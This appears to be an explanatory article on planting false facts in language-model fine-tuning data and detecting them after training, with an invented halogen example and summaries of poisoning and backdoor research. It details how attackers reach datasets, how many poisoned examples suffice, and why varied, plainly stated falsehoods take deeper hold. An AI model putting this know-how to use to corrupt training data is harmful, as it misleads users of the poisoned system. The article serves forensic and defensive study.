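# Planted false facts in fine-tuning data and how to detect them after training

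## What planted false facts are and what an investigator has to work with

Data poisoning is the deliberate insertion or alteration of training data to make a machine-learning model perform worse or behave as an attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers attacked software that generated signatures for computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers. An attacker can also target large language models, which answer questions in ordinary prose, by putting false statements about one subject into their training data. The model may then fail on that subject while performing normally elsewhere. This damage is easy to miss, and it is hard to trace because each false statement on its own looks like an ordinary mistake.

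### Fine-tuning

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over an enormous body of text, much of it scraped from the web. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set chosen for a purpose. In its supervised form each example is a pair, a question x and the answer y that the developer wants, and training adjusts the model's weights θ, the numbers that determine its output, so as to lower the loss

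L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,<ₜ)

where i runs over the pairs and t over the tokens of each answer. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to each token of the supplied answer, given the question and the tokens before it. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. Any check on it has to come from outside, from whoever approves the pairs.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Many developers prefer LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which needs fewer computing resources. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and learns a correction to add to it: W′ = W + BA, up to a constant scaling factor. B and A are thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 correction to it has 131,072, under 1% as many. Practitioners call the thin matrices an adapter. Training on false pairs can plant a false fact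 with either method, but LoRA can make the investigation easier. If the developer kept the adapter as a separate file, that file contains everything fine-tuning changed, and the model without it is the base model, meaning the model before the fine-tuning under investigation.

### Planted facts, clusters and an invented example

A planted fact is a false statement that someone deliberately puts into training data so that the model learns it. A cluster is a set of planted examples that share a subject and push the model in the same direction. Each cluster targets a skill or area of knowledge, called the targeted capability, which an investigator measures by the model's accuracy on a set of test questions.

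This example and its figures are invented. A company fine-tunes a chemistry assistant on 10,000 question-answer pairs. Somebody has slipped in 100 pairs that state false facts about the halogens, the group of elements that includes fluorine, chlorine, bromine and iodine. In one pair, the answer is that iodine is the most electronegative halogen (fluorine is). In another, the answer is that boiling points fall from fluorine to iodine (they rise). The table gives the accuracy of the base model, the model after a clean run (the same fine-tuning without the planted pairs) and the model the company actually has.

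| Invented example | Halogen questions | Other chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 74% | 72% |
| After a clean run | 80% | 78% |
| After the poisoned run | 50% | 77% |

The poisoned model scores 30 points lower than the clean run on halogens and 1 point lower on the rest of chemistry. The rest of chemistry is the control capability, a comparable skill that the cluster does not target, used to separate targeted damage from general change. Investigators seldom have a clean run, because producing one requires knowing which pairs to leave out, but they can estimate the loss from the base model and the control. In the poisoned run, other chemistry rose 5 points, from the base model's 72% to 77%. If halogens had also gained 5 points, they would be at 79%, so the estimated loss is 29 points, close to the true 30. This estimate assumes that honest fine-tuning would have helped both subjects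 about equally, which holds for these made-up numbers but may not hold for real ones.

The company could easily overlook all this. Suppose halogen questions make up 5% of its chemistry test. The poisoned model would then score just under 76% overall, compared with 72% for the base model, and the fine-tuning would look like a success. NIST notes that poisoning which degrades a whole model usually shows up in standard performance figures, but a cluster this narrow may not. Spot-checking the data is not much more reliable. A chemist who reads 100 of the 10,000 pairs at random has a little over a one in three chance of seeing no planted pairs, and one who does see a planted pair will probably assume it is an accidental error.

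### Neighbouring problems

The closest category to a cluster in NIST's taxonomy is subpopulation poisoning. It falls between availability poisoning, which degrades a model on everything, and targeted poisoning in the narrow sense, which changes its output on a few chosen inputs. Subpopulation poisoning affects a whole class of inputs that share certain features or lie close together in the model's internal representation. The attacker needs little knowledge of the model and a number of examples proportional to the size of the class. NIST also cites an impossibility result on such attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, and calls targeted poisoning notoriously hard to defend against, which is a good reason to plan for investigation after the fact. Much of this vocabulary was developed for classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Systematic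 Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* that it fits text-generating models badly.

Planted facts differ from backdoors, the best-known form of poisoning in language models, because they need no trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction that makes the model carry out the attacker's chosen activity when a trigger phrase is in the input, and behave normally under almost all other conditions. In Fendley and colleagues' terms, planted facts have an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker leaves the question unchanged and relies on the altered answer alone. Any ordinary question about halogens can therefore bring out the damage, so a cluster of planted facts is easier to observe than a backdoor, provided somebody asks about halogens. However, defences that try to reconstruct a hidden trigger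 don't help, because planted facts don't have one.

Random label noise consists of wrong answers that share no common subject or direction. One noisy pair may overstate the reactivity of iodine and another may understate it, so their effects partly cancel, whereas the effects of the pairs in a cluster add up.

Honest errors are much harder to tell apart from planting. A contributor who misremembers the trends in the periodic table could write a hundred wrong halogen pairs in good faith, and the model would learn from them exactly as it learns from malicious ones. The two differ only in intent, which the text doesn't show. NIST reports a similar finding for backdoors, which can't be distinguished from naturally occurring features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. The distinction matters a great deal when the company decides whether to trust a supplier again, but it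 hardly matters for repair, since the company wants the wrong pairs out whoever wrote them.

Finally, a person with access to the weights can change what a model outputs about a subject by editing them directly. This is a form of model poisoning, which covers tampering with the parameters or the training procedure. Fendley and colleagues warn that researchers have used "poisoning" for both model poisoning and data poisoning. An investigator should distinguish the two, because after a direct edit no training example is responsible for the wrong answer. A method that ranks training examples by their contribution to that answer will still rank one first.

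### What the attacker can do

The threat model for planted facts, meaning what the attacker is able to do, is narrow. The attacker can add examples to the fine-tuning set but cannot delete sound pairs, change the weights or the training code, or decide the order in which training presents the data. An attacker who controlled the order could put the planted pairs near the end, so that less sound data came after them to undo their effect. Fendley and colleagues consider poisoning by deletion understudied.

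Planting false facts requires only one of the six capabilities that NIST lists for attacks on predictive models, which is control over part of the training data. The attacker controls that part completely, writing both the question and the answer in each pair they contribute, whereas in a clean-label attack they can alter the inputs but someone else assigns the labels. The attacker also needs no access to the model once it is in use. A backdoor requires someone to supply the trigger at that point, while planted facts can appear in answers to ordinary questions from ordinary users. Fendley and colleagues observe that many studies of data poisoning assume an attacker who knows the victim's training procedure and can practice the attack on it. Results from such studies may overstate what an outsider without that knowledge could achieve.

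The narrow threat model helps the investigator. If the company has kept the exact dataset it trained on, everything the attacker did is still somewhere among the 10,000 pairs, in readable text.

### Ways into a dataset

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, name open datasets, web scraping and third-party vendors as the weak points of data collection. Fendley and colleagues count over 100,000 public datasets on Hugging Face, the main repository for models and training data. A developer who takes a ready-made chemistry dataset from there inherits whatever its contributors put in. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses to scrape, and NIST describes how an attacker can buy domains on the list that have come up for sale and replace their pages. Published cryptographic hashes let a downloader detect the swap, but they don't help if the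 content was already false when the publisher computed the hash.

Crowdsourcing is the most direct way to plant false facts in fine-tuning data, since developers may collect instructions and preference judgements from large numbers of people. Developers also often have a stronger model write the training pairs, and a person who controls that model, its instructions or the documents it draws on can fill the dataset with false statements.

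Insiders don't need these indirect routes. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* warns that the risk to a business grows quickly when the adversary is an employee, and recommends keeping complete records of data sources and limiting who may modify training data. The records are at least as useful after an attack as before it. The same article cites a joint study in which 250 documents were enough to open a backdoor in a language model, and one person could plausibly contribute that many.

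### What has happened in practice

Most of the deliberate poisoning that the press reported in 2026 was aimed at scraped web data. In January, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) described a project that gives website owners links to faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to collect. In August, *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reported on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers and a coordinated campaign that had led DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. The episode does not show that anybody trained a model on the story, although AdNews writes that the model "absorbed" it, because a search summary normally draws on pages fetched when a user searches.

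TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that AI companies filter and review their data, so a misleading web page seldom has much effect. According to the article, the danger is greater for the systems that hospitals, banks and government agencies use, which often rely on narrower datasets with fewer security checks. Its example is a medical assistant that gives excellent advice except about one medical condition. This example fits the description of a cluster with a targeted capability, though TechRadar doesn't use that term and presents the case as a hypothetical.

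Older incidents are better documented, and NIST lists three. In the first, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, within a day in 2016. In the second, attackers sent mass emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. In the third, attackers submitted doctored ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, to make it misclassify one ransomware family. The VirusTotal case most resembles a cluster because the damage was confined to that family. In all three, the attackers exploited systems that kept learning from new input after release. A fine-tuning set that a company assembles once and then closes gives an attacker fewer chances.

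There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of planted facts in a language model's fine-tuning data. The closest recent research, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. The lack of a confirmed case is only mildly reassuring, because a company that found a cluster of planted facts in its own data would have little reason to announce it, and a company that never tested its model subject by subject would probably not have found one.

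### What the investigator may hold

NIST uses the term "poison forensics" for tracing a detected attack on a deployed model back to its source in the training set. How far an investigator can get depends on what the developer has kept.

| Item | What it permits |
|---|---|
| The finished model, through queries only | Accuracy tests on one subject after another |
| The finished model, with its weights | Probes (simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activations) and other examination from the inside |
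| The base model | Comparison before and after fine-tuning; a starting point for retraining |
| The fine-tuning dataset | Fact-checking and searches by subject; with the weights, attribution of wrong answers to examples and searches for suspicious groups |
| Checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) | Dating the damage; attribution that follows the course of training |
| Records of who supplied what | Sorting suspect pairs by source; evidence about intent |
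| A symptom, such as a known wrong answer | A starting point for attribution |

An investigator needs at least the finished model and its training data to identify the examples responsible. With the model alone, the chemistry company could establish that its assistant is weak on halogens, but not why. Comparing the assistant with the base model shows whether the weakness is new. A score of 50% on halogens could mean that the assistant had always been poor at them, but the base model scores 74%, so the weakness appeared during fine-tuning.

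Checkpoints are more useful when the developer has also logged the order of the data. If accuracy on halogen questions drops between two checkpoints, the pairs used in that interval are worth examining, although random shuffling will usually have spread the planted pairs over the whole run, making them harder to locate this way. Records of who supplied each pair can shorten the search far more. If 90 of 100 suspect pairs came from one contributor, the company has a lead that no analysis of the weights could provide, and it can check everything else that contributor submitted.

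Counterfactual removal means retraining without the suspect examples to see whether the damage disappears. It requires the base model, the full dataset, the original training code and settings, and enough computing power for another run. Unlearning adjusts the finished model to approximate one that was never trained on the suspect examples. It avoids full retraining but still requires the weights and a list of those examples.

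The symptom is the item most likely to be missing. If a user complains that the assistant called iodine the most electronegative halogen, the investigator has a question, a wrong answer and a subject to search for. Without such a complaint, the investigator has only 10,000 fine-tuning pairs and a model that looks better than its predecessor, and must first work out which part of chemistry to test.

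## How a model comes to accept a planted fact

A planted pair changes the model's weights in the same way as a correct one. For each batch of pairs, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then takes a gradient step, moving all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A single step rarely changes an answer, but the model can learn a planted fact because many steps move the weights in the same direction.

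### What a step does to the true answer

Take an answer that consists of one token. The model gives every token k in its vocabulary a score z_k, known as a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

If the pair supplies the false answer f, the loss is −log p_f, and its slope with respect to the scores is

∂L/∂z_f = p_f − 1, and ∂L/∂z_k = p_k for every other token k

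Moving against the slope raises the false answer's score in proportion to 1 − p_f and lowers every other score in proportion to its token's current probability. The true answer usually starts with most of the probability, so its score falls furthest. Suppose the invented chemistry assistant, when asked for the most electronegative halogen, initially gives fluorine a probability of 90% and iodine 2%. Per unit of step size, a planted pair raises iodine's score by 0.98 and lowers fluorine's by 0.90, although the pair never mentions fluorine.

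Each training step changes the model's weights, which changes the scores it gives to possible answers. The model uses the same weights to answer rewordings of the question and related questions, so training on a planted question-answer pair affects those answers too. Training on pairs with correct answers counteracts this effect by changing the same weights.

Each planted pair changes the weights partly in a direction it shares with the rest of the cluster and partly in a direction of its own. Over n pairs, the shared parts add up to n times the shared part of a single pair. The individual parts point in unrelated directions, so their sum grows only with about the square root of n. In a cluster of 100 pairs, the shared change is 100 times that of a single pair, while the individual changes add up to only about 10 times that of a single pair. This is an approximation, because each training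 step changes the starting point of the next, but it explains why a cluster changes the model more than the same number of random errors.

Random errors do not cancel completely, because training on any wrong answer to the electronegativity question makes the model less likely to answer fluorine. But if twenty careless question-answer pairs are split evenly among chlorine, bromine, iodine and astatine, each wrong answer is reinforced only five times, while twenty planted pairs all reinforce iodine.

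### From a steady push to a sudden flip

The gap between the log-probabilities of the true answer y⁺ and the false answer y⁻ to the same question x measures how far this has gone:

ΔLL = log p(y⁺ | x) − log p(y⁻ | x)

For fluorine and iodine it starts at log(0.90/0.02), about 3.8. Once it falls below zero, the model prefers the false answer.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, followed this gap through training. They continued the pre-training of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on running text instead of question-answer pairs. The texts covered 52 facts, each with a true answer and a believable wrong one, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 78 for the atomic number of gold. The texts ranged in style from encyclopedia entries to forum posts, and the researchers varied the share that gave the wrong answer.

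With 10% of the texts false, the models gave the planted answer 5–9% of the time. At 50% the figure was 27–33%, and at 90% and 100% it passed 55% at every model size, reaching about 64% in the largest. The results at 50% contradict the abstract, which gives a figure of over 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%. Answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25–35% throughout. The models moved from the true answer to the planted one without becoming much more undecided, so an investigator should not expect a model to hesitate over a planted fact.

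The share of wrong preferences hardly moved over long stretches of training, then jumped within a short interval. This happened in small and large models and at low and high shares of false text. Churina and colleagues suggest that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a threshold. Part of the abruptness may come from the measure, since a question counts as flipped only when ΔLL crosses zero. A gap that slid steadily from 3.8 to −0.5 would look like a plateau followed by a jump. That could explain the pattern for a single question, but it less easily explains a jump in many questions at once. In either case, an investigator who uses checkpoints to date the damage should allow for the possibility that planted examples were affecting the model for some time before accuracy fell.

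When all the text was false, the first visible shift came after about 1,000 steps. The paper gives this as about 100,000 tokens, but at its settings of four sequences per step and up to 256 tokens per sequence, the total could be as high as about a million. Those steps would cover about 4,000 texts, or 77 for each fact if the texts were evenly spread.

The same study measured where in the network the false answers overtook the true ones. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens converts the state after any layer into token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the false answers took the lead mainly between layers 25 and 36, at the top of the stack. Some did so earlier, such as "okapi", which overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9. After training on purely false text, the average score gap at layer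 36 was about −7.3, where a negative gap favours the planted answer. With 50% false text, the gap was about −1.5. With 10%, it was still positive, although the planted answer led on some questions.

To test whether these layers mattered, Churina and colleagues ran the poisoned model and replaced its internal state at one layer with the state of a clean model at the same point. This activation patching restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases, and worked best in layers 29 to 36. It worked less well when the model preferred the planted answer more strongly. This is weaker evidence about where the fact is stored than it may appear, because a state copied from a late layer of the clean model already contains most of that model's answer. The researchers claim only that these layers take part in expressing the belief.

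A model that has switched to a false answer can also generate explanations for it. When the researchers asked for reasons at early checkpoints, up to about 300 steps, the model gave fluent but false ones, such as that helium has atomic number 4 because it has 4 protons. After 1,000 steps, the model still gave the false answers, but its explanations broke down into repetition. This may be partly because the training corpus contained only the test facts, which made it much narrower than a real fine-tuning set.

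### How deep the acceptance goes

A model's preference for one answer over another doesn't show that it will use the false fact anywhere else. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder standard, calling a belief deep if the model applies the fact in related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements. "Belief" here is shorthand for these measurements.

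Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the false fact is true. A language model then writes 40,000 documents set in that world, each about 500 tokens long, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and used the mixture to train a LoRA adapter on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, planting one fact per model. Without the web texts, the models tended to bring up the planted fact when answering unrelated questions. The study covered 24 false facts in four classes of plausibility.

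| Class | Example of a planted claim | Under challenge | Strictest internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its BRICS application in January 2025 | Held | None told apart from true facts |
| Events before the cutoff | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Held | 3 of 5 not told apart |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Told apart |
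| Egregious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way | Told apart |

Success in planting false claims about events after the training cutoff is the weakest evidence that fine-tuning changes what a model accepts. The unmodified model already treated many of those claims as plausible, because the true events were surprising and absent from its training data.

The researchers also tested the models on related tasks where the planted fact mattered but was not mentioned. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F) had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false version or the true one, and the scores excluded responses that did not clearly fit either. The SDF models applied the planted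 facts consistently, except those in the egregious class, which they used less often in practical tasks. They also applied the planted facts when the questions were in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean, although all the training documents were in English. Transfer was weaker in the small models that Churina and colleagues questioned in Russian. Correct answers fell in Russian too, but more of the replies were ambiguous.

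The first challenge was an instruction telling the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. In the second, the model had to find the errors in a text built on the planted fact. In the third, another model argued against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Most planted facts survived all three, and some models defended them with details from the synthetic documents. Six facts planted in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, also withstood longer reasoning, with up to 1,200 tokens of critical reflection. The model changed its position in 10% or fewer of its reasoning traces. One trace mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on the planted figure of 450°F.

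For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a logistic regression on the layer 35 activations, to separate 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to the planted facts. Outside the egregious class, the probe mostly classified the planted statement as true and, less expectedly, the original correct statement as false. This matches the step calculation above, in which raising one answer lowers the other.

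In a stricter test, the researchers checked whether any probe could separate planted falsehoods from truths. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts to the test that they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out. They included planted true facts so that a probe could not succeed merely by recognising synthetic training. The probes still caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it. An investigator therefore cannot expect a probe to catch every planted falsehood. Even when a probe detects a difference, that does not prove that the model disbelieves the statement. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary text, for example, and the probe may have picked up on that.

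In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to produce 25 single-fact models, each trained on 10,000 documents, as a baseline for a different technique. They used the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words, to measure how strongly terms such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared in the middle layers. Fine-tuning made these terms faint when a model processed the false fact it had learned, but left them prominent for other false facts. The single-fact models lost some of the original model's ability to tell real entities from invented ones, though their scores on three general benchmarks stayed within noise of the original's.

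Fine-tuning appears to implant a false fact more deeply than prompting or editing the weights directly. Slocum and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit, which edits a single association in the weights, and the most persuasive of 20 system prompts. The prompted model used the false fact but often dropped it when challenged. AlphaEdit could change one aspect of a fact but failed to produce a coherent belief.

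### Why grossly false claims stay brittle

What a model believes before fine-tuning predicts much of how far it will accept a planted fact. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question, and found that it explained about 60% of the variation between the 24 facts on most of their measures. The model's own rating of each claim's plausibility, on a scale from 1 to 10, predicted less. In terms of ΔLL, an egregious falsehood starts with a larger gap to close, and more training helps to close it. With 10,000 documents, the models already accepted the subtle falsehoods and the events before the cutoff when questioned directly, while belief in the egregious ones kept rising with more documents.

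A model can give the planted answer when asked directly but reject it when challenged, which a larger gap does not explain. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. This is probably because the documents changed the model's answers to questions about the law without changing everything else it had learned about orbits and gravitation. When asked to find errors, the model uses that other knowledge, which conflicts with the planted law. A false vote count or a golfer's false career decision is connected to little else the model has learned, so the model has little knowledge that would contradict it.

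Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts shifted more than specialised ones, so familiarity alone doesn't protect a fact. However, all their false answers were designed to be believable, so their study provides little evidence about absurd claims. The false halogen pairs probably lie between the subtle and the egregious classes, since they are believable to a layperson but contradict trends described in many textbooks in the model's training data. The assistant might then give the planted answer to a direct question but still reach fluorine through reasoning in a longer discussion.

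### What carries over to question-answer pairs

These experiments mostly used documents, whereas the cluster in the chemistry example consists of question-answer pairs. Slocum and colleagues repeated part of their work with synthetic conversations. Conversations worked as well as documents when the loss covered both the user's question and the assistant's reply, but belief was weaker when it covered only the reply, as is usual in supervised fine-tuning. They also trained the GPT-4.1 family on such conversations and reported strong belief, strongest in the largest model. Results from documents are therefore a fair guide to whether question-answer pairs can plant a fact, though the effect per example may be smaller with pairs.

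Varying the examples has more effect on whether the model uses the fact in other tasks than on whether it repeats it. With the total held at 40,000 documents, a wider range of document types made little difference to answers to direct questions but greatly improved performance on tasks that used the fact indirectly. So a hundred rewordings of the iodine pair could teach the assistant to recite one false answer, whereas a hundred pairs that apply the same error to bonding, reactivity and displacement reactions would be more likely to damage its work on halogens generally.

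The model's belief in the false claim hardly changed when the researchers rewrote the documents to cite famous institutions, invented ones, or none. Stating the claim plainly and consistently increased belief much more than making the documents realistic. An implausible source is therefore no reason to dismiss a suspect pair as harmless.

### Documents that carry a warning

Even an explicit warning in the training documents may do little to stop a model from believing a planted fact. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a notice that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A stronger version also listed the false parts. Both notices reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. The models could recognise the warning, and when asked, they identified the documents as untrustworthy.

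The loss formula helps explain this result. Training raises the probability of each token in a false statement even when a warning precedes it. The formula does not require the model to learn the statement only as an example of a falsehood, though the model may do so. Something like this happened when Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt declared the facts false and told the model to pretend they were true. After they removed the prompt, the model no longer held the false belief. Their explanation is that the training changed how the model plays a role without changing its ordinary answers.

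A dataset supplied in good faith could have the same effect as a planted cluster. If a chemistry publisher included a hundred common misconceptions about halogens, each labeled "false", the assistant might still come to accept some of them. An investigator should therefore treat such examples as a possible cause of the assistant's errors, even when the labels are correct.

### Number or share

The same 100 planted pairs might have done less harm if the company had trained on 100,000 pairs instead of 10,000. This would be true if the harm depends on the planted pairs' share of the data rather than their number.

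Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The 250-document figure mentioned earlier comes from their pre-training experiments, in which that many poisoned documents opened a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

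Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the chemistry company's case. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed, and measured how often the trigger made it comply. The trigger's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference, and tests with GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same pattern.

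These were all backdoors, and the result may not carry over to planted facts. A trigger is a string that almost never occurs in honest data, so nothing in the clean examples contradicts what the model learns about it. A false statement about iodine has to overcome what the model has already learned, and honest pairs about iodine contradict it. Souly and colleagues leave open whether other behaviours need more data. Their design also matters here, because for every poisoned request they included a harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. They enlarged the clean data by adding harmless instructions, so the balance between harmful requests with and without the trigger stayed the same.

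That suggests counting a different share. Suppose the dataset gives the false answer to a question n_f times and the true answer n_t times, and the model considers no other answer. The total loss on that question is

L = −n_f log p_f − n_t log p_t

and it is lowest when p_f = n_f / (n_f + n_t). A model trained all the way to this minimum would give the false answer in proportion to its share of the pairs on that question. Pairs about anything else do not enter the formula, although they can still affect the answer indirectly through shared weights. Fine-tuning usually stops before the minimum, so the model's earlier knowledge also counts. The figures in *Layer of Truth* fit this roughly: with equal numbers of true and false texts, the planted answer stayed well below half. They cannot settle the dispute, because the corpus contained only the test facts, and the number of false texts therefore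 rose together with their share.

More direct evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who trained models on 8,000 synthetic documents mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary web text. The planted fact appeared less in unrelated contexts, but the models still believed it. So for facts too, unrelated data seems to dilute the visible side effects more than the belief. Adding 90,000 pairs on organic chemistry would probably do little to protect the company, while a few dozen correct pairs on electronegativity might help a good deal. If the data contained five correct pairs on that point and five planted ones, the planted pairs would make up 0.05% of the 10,000 pairs but 50% of the relevant ones.

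It remains uncertain how many examples it takes to plant a fact. Slocum and colleagues usually saw belief emerge after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, while *Layer of Truth* found the first shifts after about 77 short texts per fact. The two studies differ in model size, text length and test of success, and neither used a small cluster of pairs hidden in an otherwise sound dataset. Repetition narrows the difference somewhat. With the number of training steps fixed, 2,000 documents used many times planted the plausible facts about as well as 40,000 used once, although belief in one egregious claim fell from 80% to 50%. To judge whether 100 planted pairs could have caused the damage, an investigator therefore needs to know how many times the model was trained on them.

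## How planted facts damage a targeted capability

The chemistry company's halogen test contains many questions that no planted pair answers, so a 30-point loss on it suggests that the damage extends well beyond the false statements. Wrong facts can weaken a capability in four ways. First, the model answers the planted questions wrongly. Second, errors spread to related entities, such as other elements, and along relations, such as boiling point or electronegativity. Third, the model reasons correctly from a false premise. Fourth, training on falsehoods may weaken the model's internal separation of true statements from false ones, which could lower accuracy on any subject.

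### The planted questions and the rest of the test

Suppose a share q of the test questions asks directly for a planted fact. If accuracy falls by a points on those questions and by b points on the others, the total fall is

q·a + (1 − q)·b

Suppose a tenth of the halogen questions are about planted facts, and the assistant gets all of them wrong where a clean run would have got 80% right. These questions then account for 0.1 × 80 = 8 of the 30 points lost. The other 22 must come from the remaining 90% of questions, which are about facts that nobody falsified, so accuracy on those would have to fall by about 24 points.

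Wrong answers sometimes have a narrower effect. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 2,000 correctly answered medical exam questions about other subjects and 125 fever questions with wrong answers. On a separate test, the model scored 79.8% on fever questions, the same as the base model. In three further versions, the researchers had a language model swap the diseases, symptoms or organs in the questions, and fever accuracy rose slightly. They conclude that a bare wrong answer damages only the link between one question and its answer, so the model fails only on test questions that closely resemble that question.

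This is weak evidence that a cluster of bare wrong answers is harmless. In the version with wrong answers, the researchers replaced each correct option with a random one. The 125 pairs therefore shared a subject, but their errors had no common direction, which makes them closer to label noise than to a cluster.

### Errors that spread along relations

Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) measured spread more directly in *RESTOR*. They designed their experiments to evaluate unlearning, but they first had to damage a model by planting false facts in it, so their work is also a study of planted facts.

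The researchers collected 1,051 facts about 50 well-known people from Wikidata, an open database. Each fact links a person to a value through a relation such as place of birth, occupation or award received. They replaced the true value with a plausible wrong one in a subset of the facts, and GPT-4 then wrote 3,000 passages, each stating five false facts about one person. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. In most versions, GPT-4 also mixed in true statements about unrelated subjects, such as countries and historic places. They trained Llama-3 8B on the passages with LoRA for five epochs. This was continued pre-training on running text, not fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, so the damage may differ in size for the chemistry assistant.

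Each test prompt gave the model five examples of the same relation for other people, then asked for the fact. The model's answer was sampled three times, and GPT-3.5 judged whether most of the answers were acceptable. A manual check of 100 judgements found 94 correct. In one published example, GPT-3.5 rejected the Bharat Ratna as an award received by Nelson Mandela, although he received it in 1990. A little of the measured damage is therefore probably judging error.

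| Unrelated true facts per passage | Average length in tokens | Accuracy on the 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Model before corruption | – | 65.84% |
| 0 | 46 | 61.46% |
| 5 | 124 | 50.71% |
| 10 | 180 | 49.35% |
| 15 | 233 | 50.36% |
| 20 | 283 | 45.72% |
| 25 | 326 | 44.45% |

False facts alone lowered the model's score by about 4 points, but the same false facts mixed with the least related true text lowered it by 21. Rezaei and colleagues call this result surprising. They attribute it to the added text making the passages longer and more varied, which fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that variety helps a model use a planted fact in other tasks. However, the passages grew to seven times their original length as the true facts accumulated, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of length from that of variety. Either way, an investigator should not dismiss a document as harmless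 just because most of its sentences are true.

The pattern held in other settings. Mistral 7B's score fell from 51.95% to 35.03% with 20 true facts per passage. When GPT-4 wrote the unrelated text first and inserted the false facts afterwards, Llama-3's score fell further, to about 40%. More training also lowered the score, from 62.15% after three passes to 50.22% after ten. However, that series gives 58.37% after five passes, while the main results give 45.72% for what appears to be the same set-up, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their exact size.

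In another test, the researchers planted false facts about 25 of the people and none about the other 25. Accuracy on the targeted people fell 17.65 points, from 66.31% to 48.66%. On the untargeted people it fell 14.65 points, from 64.97% to 50.32%, which is 83% as large a loss. Rezaei and colleagues attribute this to the relations that the two groups share, because the model had learned something wrong about occupations or birthplaces in general. In their sample outputs, corrupted models gave "musician" as the occupation of both Nelson Mandela and Aaron Burr. For the chemistry company, false boiling points for the halogens could similarly lower accuracy on the boiling points of the noble gases.

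Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, describe a mechanism that could produce this kind of spread. They write a fact as a subject s, a relation r and an answer a, and analyse a transformer with a single layer. Its store of facts is a matrix W_V, and each token t has a fixed vector φ(t). The strength with which the subject alone points to the answer, which they call fact salience, is

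S(s, r, a) = φ(a)ᵀ W_V φ(s)

This model answers a question by dividing its attention between the subject's name and the words that indicate the type of question. Ghosal and colleagues show that it can answer wrongly once the attention on the name falls to d/S or below, where d is a constant and S is how strongly the fact is stored. It then gives an answer typical of the question regardless of the name, such as "actor" for any occupation. Weakly stored facts fail first because their S is small. W_V has not changed, so the right answer is still in the weights, which is one reason to hope that unlearning can recover it.

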